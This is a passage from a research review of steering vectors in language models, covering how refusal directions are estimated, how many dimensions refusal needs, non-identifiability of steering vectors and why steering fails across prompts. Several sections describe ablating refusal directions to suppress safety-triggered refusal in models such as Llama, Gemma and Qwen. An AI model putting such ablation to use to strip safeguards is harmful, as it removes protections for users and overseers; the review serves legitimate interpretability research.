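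The three constructions differ in how they treat the mean difference δ. K-means clustering uses the centers of k groups of paired differences, and the weighted average of those centers is δ, so its subspace always contains δ. Singular value decomposition does not center the differences, and its first direction lies close to δ when the differences are similar across pairs. Principal component analysis first subtracts δ from every difference, so its directions describe how the pairs vary around δ, and its subspace may not contain δ. This probably explains why only principal component analysis failed to control safety-triggered refusal in Llama.

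However, addition can't show how many directions a behavior needs. With basis vectors v₁ to v_k and fixed strengths α₁ to α_k, the researcher adds α₁v₁ + … + α_kv_k to every activation, and that sum is a single vector. If it induces the behavior, one direction is enough to induce it, even if the researcher searched over five directions to find it. Only ablation, or steering with strengths that vary from prompt to prompt, can show that a behavior needs several directions.

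Ablation gives only an upper bound on the number of dimensions. If removing k directions works without damage, k are enough, but if it fails, a different estimator might have found k better ones. There is reason to suspect the estimate for instructed refusal, because Wang, Miehling and colleagues took those activations at the end of finished replies, from pairs that contained no instruction to refuse. The directions therefore describe refusing text the model has already read, while the test concerns a decision it makes in response to an instruction. For safety-triggered refusal, they took the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the decision. The experiment shows that these five-dimensional subspaces fail, but not that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions.

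### Why studies disagree about refusal

Several groups have found more than one direction for safety-triggered refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to look for cones in which every direction affects refusal. A cone contains all combinations of a few perpendicular basis vectors with weights of zero or more. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

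A behavior can depend on a single direction even if adding any vector from a five-dimensional cone changes it. Suppose the behavior depends only on bᵀX, where b has length 1. We can choose five perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with b. Adding any nonzero combination of them with nonnegative weights raises bᵀX. Among unit vectors in this cone, the five basis vectors at the edges raise it least. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise observed that the edges tend to degrade first.

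Their ablation results are harder to explain this way. If activations vary equally in every direction, removing a vector with a cosine of 0.45 to b leaves 89% of the readout's standard deviation. Part of the effect could come from the constant shift described in check 2, but they also have more direct evidence for several mechanisms. They first showed that ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They then searched for directions that don't affect each other this way and found several. In the model where they combined these directions, ablating more of them had a larger effect, with diminishing returns after about four.

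*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) estimated subspaces with Recursive Feature Machines, mostly in Qwen 3 reasoning models. Ablating one direction had a large effect in the two smaller models but little in the two larger ones, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ablating more directions increased the effect considerably in the 8-billion-parameter model, but ablating even five did little in the largest. Single directions from other estimators also failed in the larger models, so the choice of estimator alone doesn't explain the result.

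Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. The models Wang, Miehling and colleagues used don't write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because one direction also had a large effect in an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without such reasoning. Reasoning doesn't fully explain it either, because the small Qwen 3 models also reason. A long chain of reasoning may give a large model more chances to reconstruct what the ablation removed, but nobody seems to have tested this.

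The datasets differ as well. Winninger used 720 pairs in four languages, each matching a harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure. Linear classifiers were almost perfect on a narrow, mostly English dataset but less accurate on this one. A more varied dataset can make more directions relevant to the label, even in the same model.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed mean differences for eleven categories of refusal, such as declining hate speech, incomplete requests or questions that treat the model as human. The cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Some of the low values may reflect noise, since a direction could be estimated from as few as 32 prompts per class. Yet steering along any of the directions increased refusal in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice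 of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, which ranged from moral judgments to short expressions of confusion.

This suggests a partial reconciliation, in which one shared direction largely determines whether the model refuses and others determine how it refuses. But results at high steering strengths are weaker evidence for a single control than they appear, because the model then refuses nearly everything regardless of the direction used. Ablation also gave less uniform results. Removing a safety-derived direction suppressed most refusals in Gemma but left many in Llama, which suggests that Llama has redundant pathways.

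Finally, the studies define a successful ablation differently. Wang, Miehling and colleagues require a coherent reply that no longer refuses. Winninger also requires the reply to contain what the request asked for, so a vague or incompetent answer counts as a failure. One direction is more likely to look insufficient under the stricter measure. Winninger's two automatic judges agreed only 84% of the time.

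In Winninger's controls, ablating up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in the larger models, but the random ablations probably changed the activations much less than the real ones did. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed little in most models but fell in the largest. Some directions that strengthened the ablation did not induce refusal when added. Such a behavior has no single t under the definition of steering dimensionality, because the effect of addition levels off at fewer directions than the effect of ablation. The extra directions might help the network restore the main one after ablation without causing refusal themselves.

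One direction seems to be enough to induce refusal in most models tested. The number of directions that ablation must remove varies with the model and the data. No study has established the minimum number for any model in which removing one is not enough.

### What successful steering does not prove

Suppose a vector passes every check. It is still not the only vector that would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves this for small steps. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation, so that adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then

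J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. The vectors v₀ that satisfy this condition form the null space of J. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, although the cosine between them is only 0.20. More prompts don't help if the outputs ignore v₀ on all of them.

Ablation can distinguish the two vectors, which is another reason to test both interventions. Removing the direction of (1, 0, 0) sets the first coordinate to zero, while removing the direction of (1, 0, 5) leaves 25/26 of the first coordinate and mixes in some of the third.

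The accompanying experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they compared two steering vectors, the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations from 50 pairs of prompts. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores of the steered replies differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. The paper presents this as evidence that many different vectors are equivalent.

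Weak steering would produce the same result, because two vectors that barely change the trait will have similar effects whatever their directions. The reported effect sizes can't rule this out, since they compare the vectors with each other and not with an unsteered model. The principal component's sign is another reason for doubt. The sign is arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same axis of variation equally well. If steering along that axis had a substantial effect, the two signs would push the trait in opposite directions, and at most one could match the mean difference. The samples were also modest. With 100 independent replies per vector, an observed difference of 0.19 standard deviations would have a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.47.

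Another experiment added random vectors perpendicular to the mean difference. Trait scores again changed little, by 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the perpendicular vectors were not in the null space, because they changed the output, though mostly not the measured trait. Vectors as long as the mean difference moved Qwen's output scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far.

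*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses a ratio as further evidence that perpendicular changes matter less. It divides the change in scores from adding a perpendicular vector to v by the gap in scores between steering with v and steering with a random vector of equal length. The ratio ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. However, a ratio of about 0.71 (1/√2) would arise even if every direction affected the output equally, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, as one would expect when v moves the scores more than a random vector does.

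Some comparisons found larger differences. In a test across kinds of prompts, perpendicular vectors changed truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used for estimation. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers.

The estimated size of the null space is uncertain too. It comes from counting the directions in which activations from 200 prompts hardly vary. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, however many the model uses, and a direction without variation may be dormant. Shafran and Geva's direct measurements of sensitivity are better evidence that most directions matter little in a given context. They also found that the important directions change between contexts, so fewer directions are unimportant in all of them.

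The readout subspace is well defined even if the null space is large. In the three-coordinate example, infinitely many vectors steer identically, but the readout subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, which the gradients span. All the equivalent vectors have the same projection onto that plane. Non-identifiability is therefore a good objection to the claim that one vector represents formality, but a much weaker objection to estimating the subspace on which formality depends.

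Successful steering also shows how the network behaves in unusual states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a steered activation has probability zero of exactly matching any activation that a real prompt produces. The theorem doesn't give the distance to the nearest real activation, and a tiny distance might not matter. The Mahalanobis length from the previous section is a rough guide to that distance. When this length is large, the steering may be working through a dormant pathway.

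### When steering fails across inputs

A good average effect can hide failures on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs for estimation and 500 other prompts for testing. On about a third of the prompts, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors, and one would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect. A test should therefore report both the average effect and the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

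Two quantities computed before steering predicted which behaviors could be steered reliably: the average cosine between the individual paired differences and their mean, and the distance between the class means along δ, in within-class standard deviations. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the paired differences pointed in similar directions and the classes overlapped little. The same study found no significant correlation between separation along Fisher's direction and separation along δ. This is weak evidence about whitening, because the study had only 1,000 activations for 4,096 dimensions.

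Changing the format of the training prompts didn't make steering reliable. Seven formats, with and without instructions, worked examples or a prefilled answer, gave vectors with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. All of them worked on average, but 29% to 43% of prompts moved the wrong way. Since these vectors had measurable effects, they are better evidence that different vectors can steer the same behavior than the comparison with principal components is. Behaviors that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others. The effects on individual prompts were less consistent, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. So the failures don't come simply from a fixed set of prompts that are hard to steer.

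Steering can also fail because the strength is too low or too high. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies for 150 concepts and 50 prompts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They labeled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful or over-steered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The best range of strengths varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so no single strength worked well for all concepts and prompts.

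Only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, averaged over all the strengths tested. Formatting concepts such as emojis or capital letters did worst. The mean difference did better than a linear classifier's weights in Qwen (18.7% versus 10.7%) but slightly worse in Gemma and Llama. The classifier's weights needed strengths about 20 times as large in Qwen and Gemma, so comparing the two at equal strengths would have been meaningless.

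Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome of steering from the first few tokens of a reply. Their predictor compares activations with and without steering over the same text. The direction in which the activations moved was more informative than the distance. With mean-difference vectors, the predictor scored about 0.72 out of 1 on new concepts, and it recognized over-steering most reliably. When used to choose a steering strength for each prompt, it achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

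Some predictors of steerability can be computed without generating steered text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that the steerability of a sparse autoencoder feature is modestly correlated with how closely its neighbors crowd around it. The correlations were about 0.2 to 0.3 in magnitude in two layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. How often features were active together did not reliably predict steerability.

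Billa found a much stronger predictor for behaviors that consist of a single next word. The method takes the model's final step, which converts activations into word scores, applies it to an earlier layer, and measures how often the correct word already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in five models, the highest accuracy on this measure at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. A linear classifier could not replace this measure, because it was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

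Part of that correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. Some predictions were also clearly wrong. For the concept of odd versus even numbers, the correct word ranked first 27% of the time, but steering hardly changed its probability. When Billa converted the steering direction into word scores, the intended word, "odd", ranked 13,440th. The method also favors late layers, so it may be a poor guide for a behavior such as warmth that develops over a whole reply.
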